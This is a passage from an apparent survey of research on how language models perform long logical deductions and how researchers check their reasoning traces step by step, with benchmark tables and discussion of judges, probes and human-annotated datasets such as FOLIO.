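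It is also unclear whether longer texts lower scores more when questions need deeper reasoning. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analysed 6,550 questions about long texts. Scores were 1.16 points lower on longer texts than on shorter ones when the questions needed little reasoning depth, and 1.82 points lower when they needed more. The difference between these two drops was too uncertain to rule out zero.

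### The reasons given at depth 22

When a model correctly answers "unprovable", its trace should identify the missing fact. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full trace is public, and GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI provides only a summary. They used GPT-5.5 itself to extract and check the stated reasons, and verified 10% of the problems by hand.

GPT-5.5 answered 84 of the 100 unprovable queries at depth 22 correctly. Its summaries gave these reasons:

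| Content of the summary | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Names the missing fact | 34 |
| Blames something else that can in fact be proved | 21 |
| Gives a vague and incomplete proof | 15 |
| Gives only the final answer | 14 |

Only about 40% of the correct answers came with the correct reason. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 11% of 91. When the models wrongly called a provable query unprovable, they typically claimed that some condition had no support, although the program contained that support. In its summaries, GPT-5.5 often started the proof correctly but then lost track of it.

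Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is not faithful to the actual derivation of the query. Because they compare the trace with the correct proof, their finding is about validity, not faithfulness. If GPT-5.5's summary wrongly described one of the 6,381 facts as missing, the summary would still be faithful if the model had answered "unprovable" because it overlooked that fact. It would be unfaithful if the model had reached that answer first and then searched for a justification.

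The 29 summaries that were vague or gave only an answer are even weaker evidence, because the hidden trace may have named the missing fact even if the summary did not. The 34 correct explanations are more informative, because a model is very unlikely to pick the one missing fact by chance. They suggest that GPT-5.5 identified the missing fact for at least a third of the unprovable queries.

Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct answers came without the correct reason. Its full trace was available, so omission from a summary can't explain this, and the results are good evidence of invalid or incomplete reasoning. To test faithfulness, an experimenter could point the model to the fact it had called missing and see whether its answer changed.

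### QMFOL: up to 20 steps in English

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, published a benchmark of 2,880 English problems in June 2026. It varies a problem's depth, its number of irrelevant rules and its width, which is the number of extra conditions and alternatives in the rules. Here is a small problem of this type, with depth 2 and width 2:

- Big people are rough.
- Rough and young people are green or tall.

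Together, these rules imply that anyone who is both big and young is green or tall. If the facts are that everyone is young and nobody is tall, then "every big person is green" is true and "someone is big and not green" is false. If the only facts are that everyone is young and big, then "everyone is green" is unknown, because some people may be tall instead. Each label applies to a third of the problems.

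A language model turned the logical formulas into sentences about food, animals, university life or mathematics. It then translated the sentences back into logic, and a theorem prover checked that the label was still correct. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems by hand and found no errors.

A depth-20 problem needs 20 rules, compared with about 1,800 in PROLONG, and even the most complex QMFOL problems average only about 1,380 tokens. This small size largely explains the high scores in the next table, which are from June 2026. The last column gives the share of false statements that the model labelled "unknown". All figures are percentages.

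| Model | All problems | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules | False labelled "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 87.7 | 66.2 | 25.4 |
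| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 76.7 | 50.4 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 87.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort remained accurate even when depth and width were both 20. Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points between the simplest and most complex combinations of depth and width, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13.

Several models were biased towards answering "unknown", much as PROLONG's models were biased towards "unprovable". To reject "someone is big and not green", a model has to derive that every big person is green and recognise that this contradicts the statement. If it only looks for a proof of the statement, it finds none and answers "unknown". DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning seldom made this mistake, but it labelled about 17% of the unknown statements true or false.

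QMFOL's irrelevant rules share properties with the rules that matter. For the problem above, one might be "rough and young people are green or striped". Adding 20 such rules lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 76.7% to 50.4%. The extra rules added about 600 tokens on average, so Zheng and colleagues also tested 600 tokens of meaningless filler. Accuracy hardly changed, at 75.7%, so the drop came from the related rules rather than the added length. The unused rules in PROLONG's shared programs also resemble the rules a query needs, so some of its length effect may be a distractor effect.

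Longer filler can still reduce accuracy. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. The open model gpt-oss-120b then wrote about half as many reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In another model's traces, most of the shortening came after the first candidate answer, where models usually check their work. Stopping early could also harm long deductions, but Rodionov and colleagues didn't test rule problems.

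The wording of QMFOL's problems affected some models too. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about university life but 77.9% on mathematics problems with the same logical structures. One mathematics problem included the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The model used the fact that Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of 2, are odd, and concluded that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The correct label was "unknown", because the problem didn't define the term. The model's argument is reasonable if it may use the usual definition, so whether this is an error depends on what counts as given. PROLONG avoids such disputes by using meaningless names, but its problems are less natural.

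### Chains of 128 steps and contradictory premises

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid tested 16 open models, most of them small enough to run on a home computer. They tested each of three difficulties separately, using random strings in place of meaningful words.

The first test is a single unbranched chain of up to 128 rules. Most models scored at or near 100% at the full length, and the lowest score was 70%. The second test surrounds a four-step proof with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Unlike QMFOL's distractors, these were meant to share no terms with the proof, which makes them easier to ignore. Most models did well with 32 irrelevant rules, and some did well with all 128.

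The correct answer is always "true" in both tests. Seven of the models could write only 128 tokens, too few to spell out a 128-step proof, yet all seven scored 100% on the longest chains. They may have followed the chain internally, but a model that always answered "true" would score the same.

In the third test, the premises contradict each other. A five-step chain implies that X2 is true on the way to X5, while another premise states that X2 is false. Islam and colleagues count only "indeterminate" as correct when the question is whether X5 is true. Mistral Small 3.2 gave this answer once in 320 attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 never gave it in 320 attempts, although both had perfect scores on the longest chains and the largest number of irrelevant rules. Always answering "true" would produce almost exactly these results.

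The open model gpt-oss-20b provides better evidence of deduction. After Islam and colleagues excluded two unfinished answers, it had perfect scores on the chains and irrelevant rules. It answered "indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory problems, so it did not give the same answer regardless of the premises.

A wrong answer on the contradictory problems doesn't prove that a model missed the contradiction. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" has a valid proof. The prompt included "indeterminate" as an option but no instruction to use it when premises conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the need for balanced labels.

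The next table compares the three benchmarks.

| | PROLONG | QMFOL | Logic Chain Breaking Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Wording | Prolog with meaningless names | English on four topics | simple if-then sentences with random strings |
| Greatest depth | 22 | 20 | 128 |
| Rules in a proof of that depth | about 2,400 | 20 | 128 |
| Irrelevant rules | none in the main test | up to 20, related to the proof | up to 128, meant to be unrelated |
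| Correct answers | half provable, half unprovable | a third each true, false and unknown | the same within each test |
| Contradictory premises | impossible, as there is no negation | not tested | tested separately |

A 128-step chain is deeper than any proof in PROLONG, but it has about as many rules as a PROLONG proof of depth 10 or 12. It also has no branches, so the model never has to return to an unfinished condition.

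### Newer models and other tests

No published PROLONG results appear to cover models released after April 2026, so the benchmark doesn't show where the newest models fail. Other tests from October and November 2026 include some newer models, but those tests use different tasks.

*Certify What You Plant* measured accuracy on English problems grouped by the number of mandatory steps, which are rule applications that every proof must include. The scores are percentages from November 2026 and cover only statements that the premises prove or disprove.

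| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |

When gpt-oss-120b failed, it usually answered that the premises didn't settle the question. It reported a premise as missing, but in every error the researchers traced by hand, that premise was in the text. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found the same failure in PROLONG, but after thousands of steps rather than a dozen. Gpt-oss-120b also failed this way among problems with similar numbers of premises, so longer text can't fully explain the failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors, so 20 steps is no longer a general limit, even for open models.

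Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested whether models answer "uncertain" because they stop too early. Five models, all near 100% on the older benchmark PrOntoQA, wrote a proof and a verdict for each problem. Whenever the verdict was "uncertain", a theorem prover tried to finish the proof from the premises and the steps it had confirmed. On ProverQA problems that need six to nine steps, this raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. Across four datasets, it corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. The premises were therefore enough to prove or disprove many of the statements that the models had labelled "uncertain".

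The newest model with a published score on a related task is probably GPT-6.1-Sol. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave it the relevant rules for realistic cases with details spread over several files, and let it search the files and run code. In October 2026, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 60.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (52.6%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (51.8%). The rules in these cases form chains with an average depth of only 2.7, so the low scores have little to do with long proofs. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86.4% on tax cases and 25.2% on cases about the database system PostgreSQL, although their average depths were similar (3.7 and 4.1).

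## Checking each written step against the rules

On PROLONG, GPT-5.5 often answered "unprovable" correctly but wrongly claimed that a particular fact was missing, and only a check of the stated reason exposed the mistake. Researchers can similarly check whether each sentence of a trace follows from the theory and the earlier sentences. Unlike exact-match scoring, which compares the whole proof with the gold proof, this check can show where a proof went wrong.

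To run such a check, a program has to translate each sentence into logic. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated the problems in their dataset, PrOntoQA, with a grammar simple enough that a program can also use it to do this translation.

### Turning sentences back into logic

A PrOntoQA problem is built on an ontology, here a single chain of 3 to 10 categories in which each belongs to the next. Categories can also have properties. The generator places an individual in one category, walks up the chain for a chosen number of rule applications, called hops, and asks about the category or property it reaches. Part of Saparov and He's example, slightly reworded, is this:

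- Every cat is a carnivore.
- No carnivore is herbivorous.
- Every carnivore is a mammal.
- Fae is a cat.

The query is "Fae is not herbivorous". The gold proof takes two hops, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to not herbivorous. Each problem has only one proof, and every hop uses modus ponens. For example, all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore.

The prompt's eight worked examples show the model how to phrase its reasoning. A parser then turns each sentence of the model's trace back into a formula, and a program tries to derive that formula from the theory and the earlier steps. Sentences that the parser cannot read count as wrong.

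Saparov and He also removed a shortcut from their data. Suppose the query is whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate. In the first version, only one rule mentioned vertebrates, so a model could answer by checking whether that rule contained "not". InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-trained version of GPT-3, predicted the labels almost perfectly on this data. Saparov and He therefore added a rule about an unrelated category with the opposite property, such as "every insect is not a vertebrate".

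### Validity, atomicity and utility

Saparov and He classify each step in three ways.

**Validity** describes whether a step follows. A step is strictly valid if it follows using only the kind of deduction found in the gold proofs. It is broadly valid if it follows but needs another kind of deduction, such as combining two rules into a new one. Any other step is invalid.

**Atomicity** is about the size of the step. An atomic step applies one rule, while a non-atomic step skips at least one intermediate conclusion.

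**Utility** concerns whether a step leaves the gold proof. A step is misleading if its premises belong to the gold proof but its conclusion does not. Otherwise, it counts as correct in this respect.

| Step in a trace about Fae | Validity | Atomic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is not herbivorous. | strict | yes | correct |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal. | strict | yes | misleading |
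| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous. | strict | no | correct |
| Cats are carnivores, so no cat is herbivorous. | broad | no | correct |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid | – | – |

Saparov and He call a step canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct (not misleading), but a trace can consist almost entirely of canonical steps and still never reach the query. A sentence that copies a rule from the problem counts as a strictly valid step, and six of the eleven sentences in a five-hop gold proof are copies. Also, only the step that leaves the gold proof counts as misleading. If a trace leaves the gold proof with "Fae is a mammal" and continues to "Fae is a vertebrate", the second step is as useless as the first, but it doesn't count as misleading because its premise was already outside the gold proof.

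### Four standards for a whole proof

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the theory to the right conclusion. Sentences off that path don't affect the result, so a correct proof may contain invalid steps. The four metrics differ in which steps they accept.

| Metric | Steps accepted on the path | Accepts "Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | canonical steps only | no |
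| Skip | canonical steps and strictly valid jumps | yes |
| Broad | canonical steps and broadly valid steps | no |
| Valid | all strictly or broadly valid steps | yes |

The skip and valid metrics allow jumps of any length. A trace that went straight from the starting fact to the right conclusion would pass, even on a five-hop problem. A model that wrote only a guess would therefore score about 50% on both metrics, the same as its label accuracy.

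### What went wrong in 2022

Saparov and He ran 48 experiments with 400 problems each on GPT-3 and several versions of InstructGPT. They varied the number of hops (1, 3 or 5), the order of the sentences and the type of ontology. Fictional ontologies used invented words such as "wumpus", true ones agreed with the real world, and false ones contained rules such as "all mammals are cats". Only the largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance, so the remaining results are about that model.

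With invented words and five hops, 93.2% of the model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These published shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly wrong. Whole proofs were much less reliable. When the rules appeared in the reverse of the order in which the proof uses them, only 54.5% of the five-hop proofs passed even the valid metric, close to the score for guessing.

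To find out why proofs failed, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. Most often this was a valid, atomic but misleading step. In one example, the model had to decide whether Alex was hot. It correctly derived that Alex was a dumpus, but then used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses instead of the rule that no dumpus is hot. From there it concluded that Alex was a numpus. No rule led any further, so the model invented one, "numpuses are jompuses", followed the chain back to its starting point and answered "true" when the correct answer was "false".

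The invented rule is the most obvious fault in this trace, but the proof had already gone wrong at an earlier step. A check for validity alone would have identified the invented rule as the first fault. In smaller models, the first fault was more often an invalid or skipped step, so larger models had become better at making single deductions before they became good at choosing which ones to make.

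The model sometimes recovered from a wrong turn, but the longer it stayed off the gold proof, the less likely it was to return. Two remedies made no significant difference on 100 problems. Sampling 40 traces per problem and choosing the proof with the most combined support gave 56%, and worked examples of a search backing out of dead ends gave 55%. In the failures that Saparov and He inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so more sampling could not have helped.

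Proof accuracy was much higher with true ontologies than with fictional ones, and it did not fall between three and five hops. Saparov and He found that the model used its background knowledge to skip steps. With false ontologies, the model did only slightly worse than with fictional ones.

These failures date from 2022, but five models that Canoğlu and Qara tested in 2026 scored near 100% on PrOntoQA. The step types are still useful because they distinguish a faulty deduction from a poor choice of deduction.

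### Whether answer accuracy is enough

Saparov and He also compared the share of correct answers with the share of correct proofs in each of their 48 experiments. Answer accuracy correlated poorly with proof accuracy under the strict metric, but well under the valid metric, the most permissive one. They concluded that answer accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning ability, and that strict scoring may underestimate that ability.

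Models that labelled more PrOntoQA examples correctly also wrote more proofs that reached the right conclusion by valid steps, which is evidence for using label accuracy as the simpler measure. Much of what the strict metric rejected was harmless, because the proofs only skipped obvious steps, as people also do.

However, the agreement depended on removing the shortcut about the word "not", because with the shortcut in place the labels were almost perfect whether or not the proofs were valid. The agreement is also partly built into the metric, which accepts a bare jump to the right conclusion. Such jumps can't explain much of the agreement in the fictional problems, though, where only 2.4% of steps at five hops were non-atomic. The correlation is also between averages over whole experiments, so it doesn't show that a particular correct answer came with a valid proof.

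### Checking traces in ordinary English

PrOntoQA's parser works because the prompt fixes the phrasing. Most models write more freely, so a checker first has to translate each sentence into logic. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this for a theorem prover. In an example from ProofWriter, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both reached the correct conclusion, but two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's steps added information that the problem did not contain, and a third contradicted the premises.

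Translating steps into formulas can introduce errors. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) points out that a step in a human-written proof can fail a formal check and still be a valid inference. The writer may have left an obvious premise uncited, or the formula may not match the sentence.

Utility is harder still to carry over, because it requires a gold proof. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) replaces utility with novelty. A valid step is novel if it is not true by logic alone, does not already follow from the steps accepted so far and does not restate a premise. A solver can check these conditions without the gold proof. But a step can be valid and novel without being useful. For example, "Fae is a mammal" may not help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

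### FineLogic: what training on proofs transfers

In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapted the three criteria for judging steps for an evaluation framework called FineLogic. They used it to test whether a model learns more from proofs in English or in logical symbols.

They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on generated PrOntoQA problems with three hops and FLD problems with up to 15 steps. FLD problems combine random words ("this wormhole is catadromous") and need a wider range of deductions than PrOntoQA, including proof by contradiction.

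Each model had four versions, trained on the same problems with solutions in different styles:

- **Natural language:** the whole proof is in English.
- **Structured symbolic:** the solution defines its symbols, translates every fact into a formula and then reasons with the formulas.
- **Filtered symbolic:** this is the same, but with only the facts that the proof needs.
- **Direct symbolic:** the solution uses formulas without first defining the symbols.

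Two of the four test sets came from the same sources as the training data but had somewhat longer proofs. The other two, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, came from sources not used in training. FOLIO has problems written by people, and Multi-LogiEval has problems that chain several kinds of inference. The table gives Llama's answer accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Source used in training | Untrained, bare question | Untrained, with worked examples | Trained on English proofs | Trained on structured symbolic proofs |
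|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | yes | 31.7 | 41.0 | 67.5 | 63.2 |
| PrOntoQA | yes | 64.6 | 48.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| FOLIO | no | 54.7 | 46.5 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| Multi-LogiEval | no | 40.5 | 59.4 | 71.3 | 59.7 |

Training with English proofs raised accuracy by about 35 points on each of the familiar sources, bringing it close to perfect on PrOntoQA. On FOLIO, whose problems were written by people, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which is about five more correct answers out of 203 and could easily be chance.

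Training on English proofs raised the model's Multi-LogiEval score by almost 31 points, but some of this apparent transfer probably came from learning how to answer. The untrained model scored 40.5%, below the 50% that guessing between the two labels would give. The prompt also offered "unknown" as an answer, so the model may often have chosen that or given no usable verdict. Worked examples alone raised its score to 59.4%, about 12 points below its score after training. Qwen showed a similar rise on Multi-LogiEval, from 37.0% to 64.3%.

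Accuracy on FLD also depended on the number of proof steps. Llama trained on English proofs scored 89.5% on problems with up to 3 steps and 46.0% on those with 16 to 19 steps, which were longer than any in training. Llama trained on the structured and filtered symbolic versions scored 58.5% and 62.5% on these longest problems. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage of symbolic formats for long proofs, but Qwen scored higher on the same problems after English training (52.5%) than after training on the two symbolic versions (34.0% and 45.0%). The advantage may therefore be specific to Llama.

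### Steps that are valid, relevant and atomic

FineLogic replaces utility with relevance, and counts a step as relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. This needs no gold proof, but it is a weaker test. InstructGPT's step from dumpuses to vumpuses was misleading by PrOntoQA's definition, but it would count as relevant in FineLogic because the next step used it.

FineLogic also scores whole solutions, reporting the percentage that are all-valid, meaning every step is valid, and the equivalent percentages for relevance and atomicity.

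| Model | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama, worked examples | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama, English proofs | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama, structured symbolic proofs | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen, English proofs | 27.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, structured symbolic proofs | 35.3 | 9.1 | 19.8 |

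A single invalid step fails the whole solution, so this measure is stricter than PrOntoQA's, which reports shares of steps. If a solution had ten steps and errors were independent, an all-valid score of 40.9% would mean that about 91% of steps were valid, and GPT-4o's 7.6% would mean about 77%. The comparison with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 is also somewhat unfair, because the test requires a strict step-by-step format that the trained models had learned from thousands of proofs, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had seen it only in the prompt.

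Training Llama on English proofs led to more solutions without an invalid step and to better answers on Multi-LogiEval. Training it on symbolic proofs led to fewer unused conclusions and nearly twice as many solutions made up of single-rule steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from English because their earlier training included so much of it, whereas symbolic training requires them to learn translation and deduction together. But it is also easier in English than in formulas to merge two deductions in one sentence or add a remark that the proof never uses. For Qwen, symbolic training gave better scores on all three step measures, but English training still gave better answers on both PrOntoQA and Multi-LogiEval.

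Higher answer accuracy didn't always come with higher step validity. Llama trained on filtered symbolic proofs answered 66.7% of FLD problems correctly, slightly more than the structured version's 63.2%, but only 21.8% of its solutions were all-valid, compared with 35.0%. Choosing between the two by answer accuracy would favour the one with less reliable steps. A correlation across PrOntoQA experiments can hide cases like this.

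### Looking for the proof inside the model

Zhou and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers used to detect information in a network's internal activity. They gave each model part of a solution, recorded the activity in its last layer and trained a classifier on the recordings. They used 450 problems for training and 100 for testing, all from FLD and all needing at least 10 steps.

One probe tested whether a model's internal activity distinguished conclusions that could already be derived from those that could not yet be. Llama's score rose from 32.0% to 51.5% after training on English proofs, while Qwen's hardly changed (43.3% to 44.3%). Another probe separated facts that the proof needs from redundant ones. Direct symbolic training gave the best result for both models, 18.5%, up from 9.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Qwen. These scores would be below chance if each fact were scored separately,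 so presumably all six facts in a set must be classified correctly to count.

In the last probe, the correct label became readable between 8.0 and 9.7 steps before the end of the solution for every version of both models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training improved step-by-step writing without teaching the models to reach the answer earlier.

This probe can't establish that the remaining steps played no part in the model's answer, even if the label is readable eight steps early. The study's main text counts the remaining steps from the point after which the classifier is always right, while the appendix counts them from the first step at which it switches from wrong to right. A classifier that guessed by coin toss would make its first such switch at about the fourth step on average, leaving 11 steps in a solution of 15. A result of 8 or 9 would therefore mean very little under the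 appendix's definition. Probes also show only what information is present in the network, which the model may not use.

### How far to trust a model as the judge

FineLogic's validity and atomicity scores come from GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that judged each step from its premises and conclusion. It was right on more than 98% of 200 steps that people had checked. Even at 98% accuracy per step, about a quarter of 15-step solutions would contain at least one misjudged step (1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26). The accuracy figure also depends on the mix of steps, because a judge that approved everything would score well on a sample with few faulty steps.

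Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models as proof checkers on much harder material. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a small formal language, so a program can check whether a proof is correct. In one task, the models checked 300 short proofs, half of them faulty, and had to identify the first error in each faulty proof. In another task, each line of a proof is a claim that one formula follows from several others, and only 53 of the 300 proofs contained an error. The table gives accuracy in percent. In all but the first column of figures, a model got credit for a faulty proof only if it located the error.

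| Model | Short proofs, verdict only | Short proofs | Line-by-line proofs | Line-by-line proofs, faulty ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 94 | 96 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 92 | 84 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 23 | 2 | 2 |

The overall score on the line-by-line proofs makes a judge look better than it is, because approving every proof would score 82%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% overall but 75% on the faulty proofs, the ones a judge is meant to catch.

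Weaker models failed in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 short proofs, and Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of them. GPT-4.1, a larger model than FineLogic's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, judged nearly every line-by-line proof faulty. A judge's accuracy on one kind of proof therefore doesn't predict its accuracy on another, though these results don't refute the 98% accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, whose task was far easier.

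Length and nesting make checking harder. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four of the strongest models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with many nested assumptions. Nine of the proofs contained a single error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and was right 69% of the time, but always answering "correct" would again have scored 82%. None of the four models was newer than GPT-5.4, so current models may do better.

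Judges can also be inconsistent. GPT-5 rejected one proof because one line contained an unstated removal of a double negation, but it passed a line with the same fault in another proof.

Judges seem most reliable when they see one step at a time. When nine leading models each judged between 58 and 161 of their own faulty steps in isolation, they identified every error and gave correct counterexamples. In one of these steps, GPT-5.2 had inferred B from "A or B". These results favour FineLogic's method of judging steps separately over asking for a verdict on a whole trace. However, every step in this test was faulty, so it doesn't show how often the models would reject sound steps. Judging a step in isolation can also miss conflicts with the rest of the problem.

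### Valid traces, useful traces and the source of the answer

Puduppully and colleagues used a program to check traces on arithmetic word problems, which removes the need for a model judge. The program checks that a trace defines each quantity before using it, takes the right quantities as inputs, calculates correctly and ends with the quantity that the question asks for. In one problem, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A trace that adds the manatees instead of the glands gets the right total and would pass a judge given only the sum, but it fails the program's check.

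Only 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace at 15 operations, the length of the longest training problems. This share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and to the 31.6% reported earlier for the hardest problems. This suggests a limit to Saparov and He's finding that answer accuracy is a good stand-in for valid reasoning, since their prompts always contained examples of the same kind and length as the test problem.

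The study also raises doubts about relevance and utility as signs of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces without unnecessary calculations, 99.9% of the models' own traces at 15 operations had none either. The figure was 40.2% for models trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. When the researchers changed only which quantity the question asked for, the first group of models sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question needed. A trace without unnecessary calculations may therefore reflect the training data rather than planning. The same doubt applies to FineLogic's relevance scores, because its training styles differed in how many unneeded facts they included.

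Writing a trace can evidently help a model answer correctly even when the trace is invalid and can't be read as a proof. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 30% of the sentences of each training trace. The resulting models wrote similarly scrambled traces, none of which passed the check. Yet they answered 74.9% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 24.7% for models trained to answer without a trace.

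A model can also write a valid trace that played no part in reaching its answer, and no step check can detect this. Like the after-the-fact proof about Bob, a perfect trace about Fae could come from a model that already knew that cats eat meat and settled on "true" before writing. The trace would get full marks on every metric in PrOntoQA and FineLogic. A theory that contradicts the real world can expose such a model. If the theory stated that all carnivores are herbivorous, the model would still answer "true", whereas using the rules would change the answer. InstructGPT did almost as well with false ontologies as with invented words, so it was not simply recalling facts there. Recall may still explain much of its higher scores with true ontologies, but the validity of its steps can't show how much.

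## Problems written by people and errors in their logical annotation

PrOntoQA, RuleTaker and the other generated datasets repeat a small number of sentence patterns. Training on such problems may not help much with problems that people wrote. In FineLogic's experiments, for example, training greatly improved Llama's accuracy on similar problems but barely changed its accuracy on FOLIO. Human-written problems have more varied wording, often depend on background knowledge and have less regular proofs. People also write the labels and logical formulas for these problems, and audits published in 2026 found many errors in them.

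### FOLIO and P-FOLIO

*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1,430 conclusions, each paired with one of 487 short stories. A story is a set of premises that together form the theory. Each conclusion is labelled true, false or unknown, as in the open-world version of ProofWriter. Students and researchers with training in logic wrote 304 of the stories from scratch, using random Wikipedia pages for ideas. They wrote the other 183 by filling in templates that chain several syllogisms together.

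FOLIO uses 4,351 different words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker. Writers often left out facts that readers take for granted, such as that if place A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Reviewers added these facts as extra premises. The task also requires reading sentences as a logician would. Computer science students who knew formal logic answered 96% of the test questions correctly, while community college and high school students scored 62%, slightly below GPT-4's 64%.

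Every sentence comes with a formula in first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects and their properties. *P-FOLIO* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added proofs written by six annotators. For each step, the annotator wrote a conclusion, cited one or two premises or earlier steps, and named the inference rule. The longest proofs have 20 steps, and proofs with six or more steps took about an hour each on average.

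The next table shows one of these problems, with the sentences slightly shortened. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", ∃x "there is an x", → "implies", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not".

| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some monitors in the lab are made by AOC. | ∃x ∃y (LabMonitor(x) ∧ AOC(x) ∧ ¬(x = y) ∧ LabMonitor(y) ∧ AOC(y)) |
| 2 | All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices. | ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)) |
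| 3 | If a monitor is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p. | ∀x (Discounted(x) → A1080p(x)) |
| 4 | If a monitor's resolution is 1080p, it does not support the type-C port. | ∀x (A1080p(x) → ¬TypeC(x)) |
| 5 | LG34 is in the lab. | LabMonitor(lg-34) |
| Conclusion | LG34 does not have a resolution of 1080p. | ¬A1080p(lg-34) |

The human proof has two steps. Premises 5 and 2 imply that LG34 is cheaper than its original price, and premise 3 then implies that its resolution is 1080p. The conclusion is therefore false.

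Even this simple translation involves choices. Sentence 5 says that LG34 is in the lab but not that it is a monitor. The formula adds that it is a monitor, and the proof would fail without this addition. In the first formula, "some monitors" is translated as "at least two", though logicians often take "some" to mean "at least one".

### Training on symbolic puzzles

If models can learn logic separately from wording, practice on purely symbolic puzzles should help with problems in ordinary English. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested this with three kinds of puzzle:

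- **Deduction:** find truth values for the variables that make a formula true.
- **Induction:** find the next number in a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30.
- **Abduction:** work backwards from a goal to the truth values that would make it true.

Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote up to five solutions to each of 16,500 puzzles. Cao and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on these solutions. They removed very short responses but didn't check whether the rest were correct. The larger Llama solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles and 16% of the abduction puzzles in the test, so many of the solutions it wrote for training were probably wrong.

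Cao and colleagues compared four training methods. The first updates all the model's parameters, and the second, LoRA, trains only small matrices added to the existing ones. Up-scaling inserts new layers and trains only those. Upcycling adds copies of some of the model's components, along with a router that chooses which copy to use. They trained 64 versions in total, applying each method to two student models with two sources of solutions and four training sets (one for each kind of puzzle and one mixture).

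The tests were FOLIO and four other sets of realistic problems, including detective puzzles and WinoWhy, in which the model judges whether an explanation of what a pronoun refers to is sound. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the lowest and highest scores among the trained versions.

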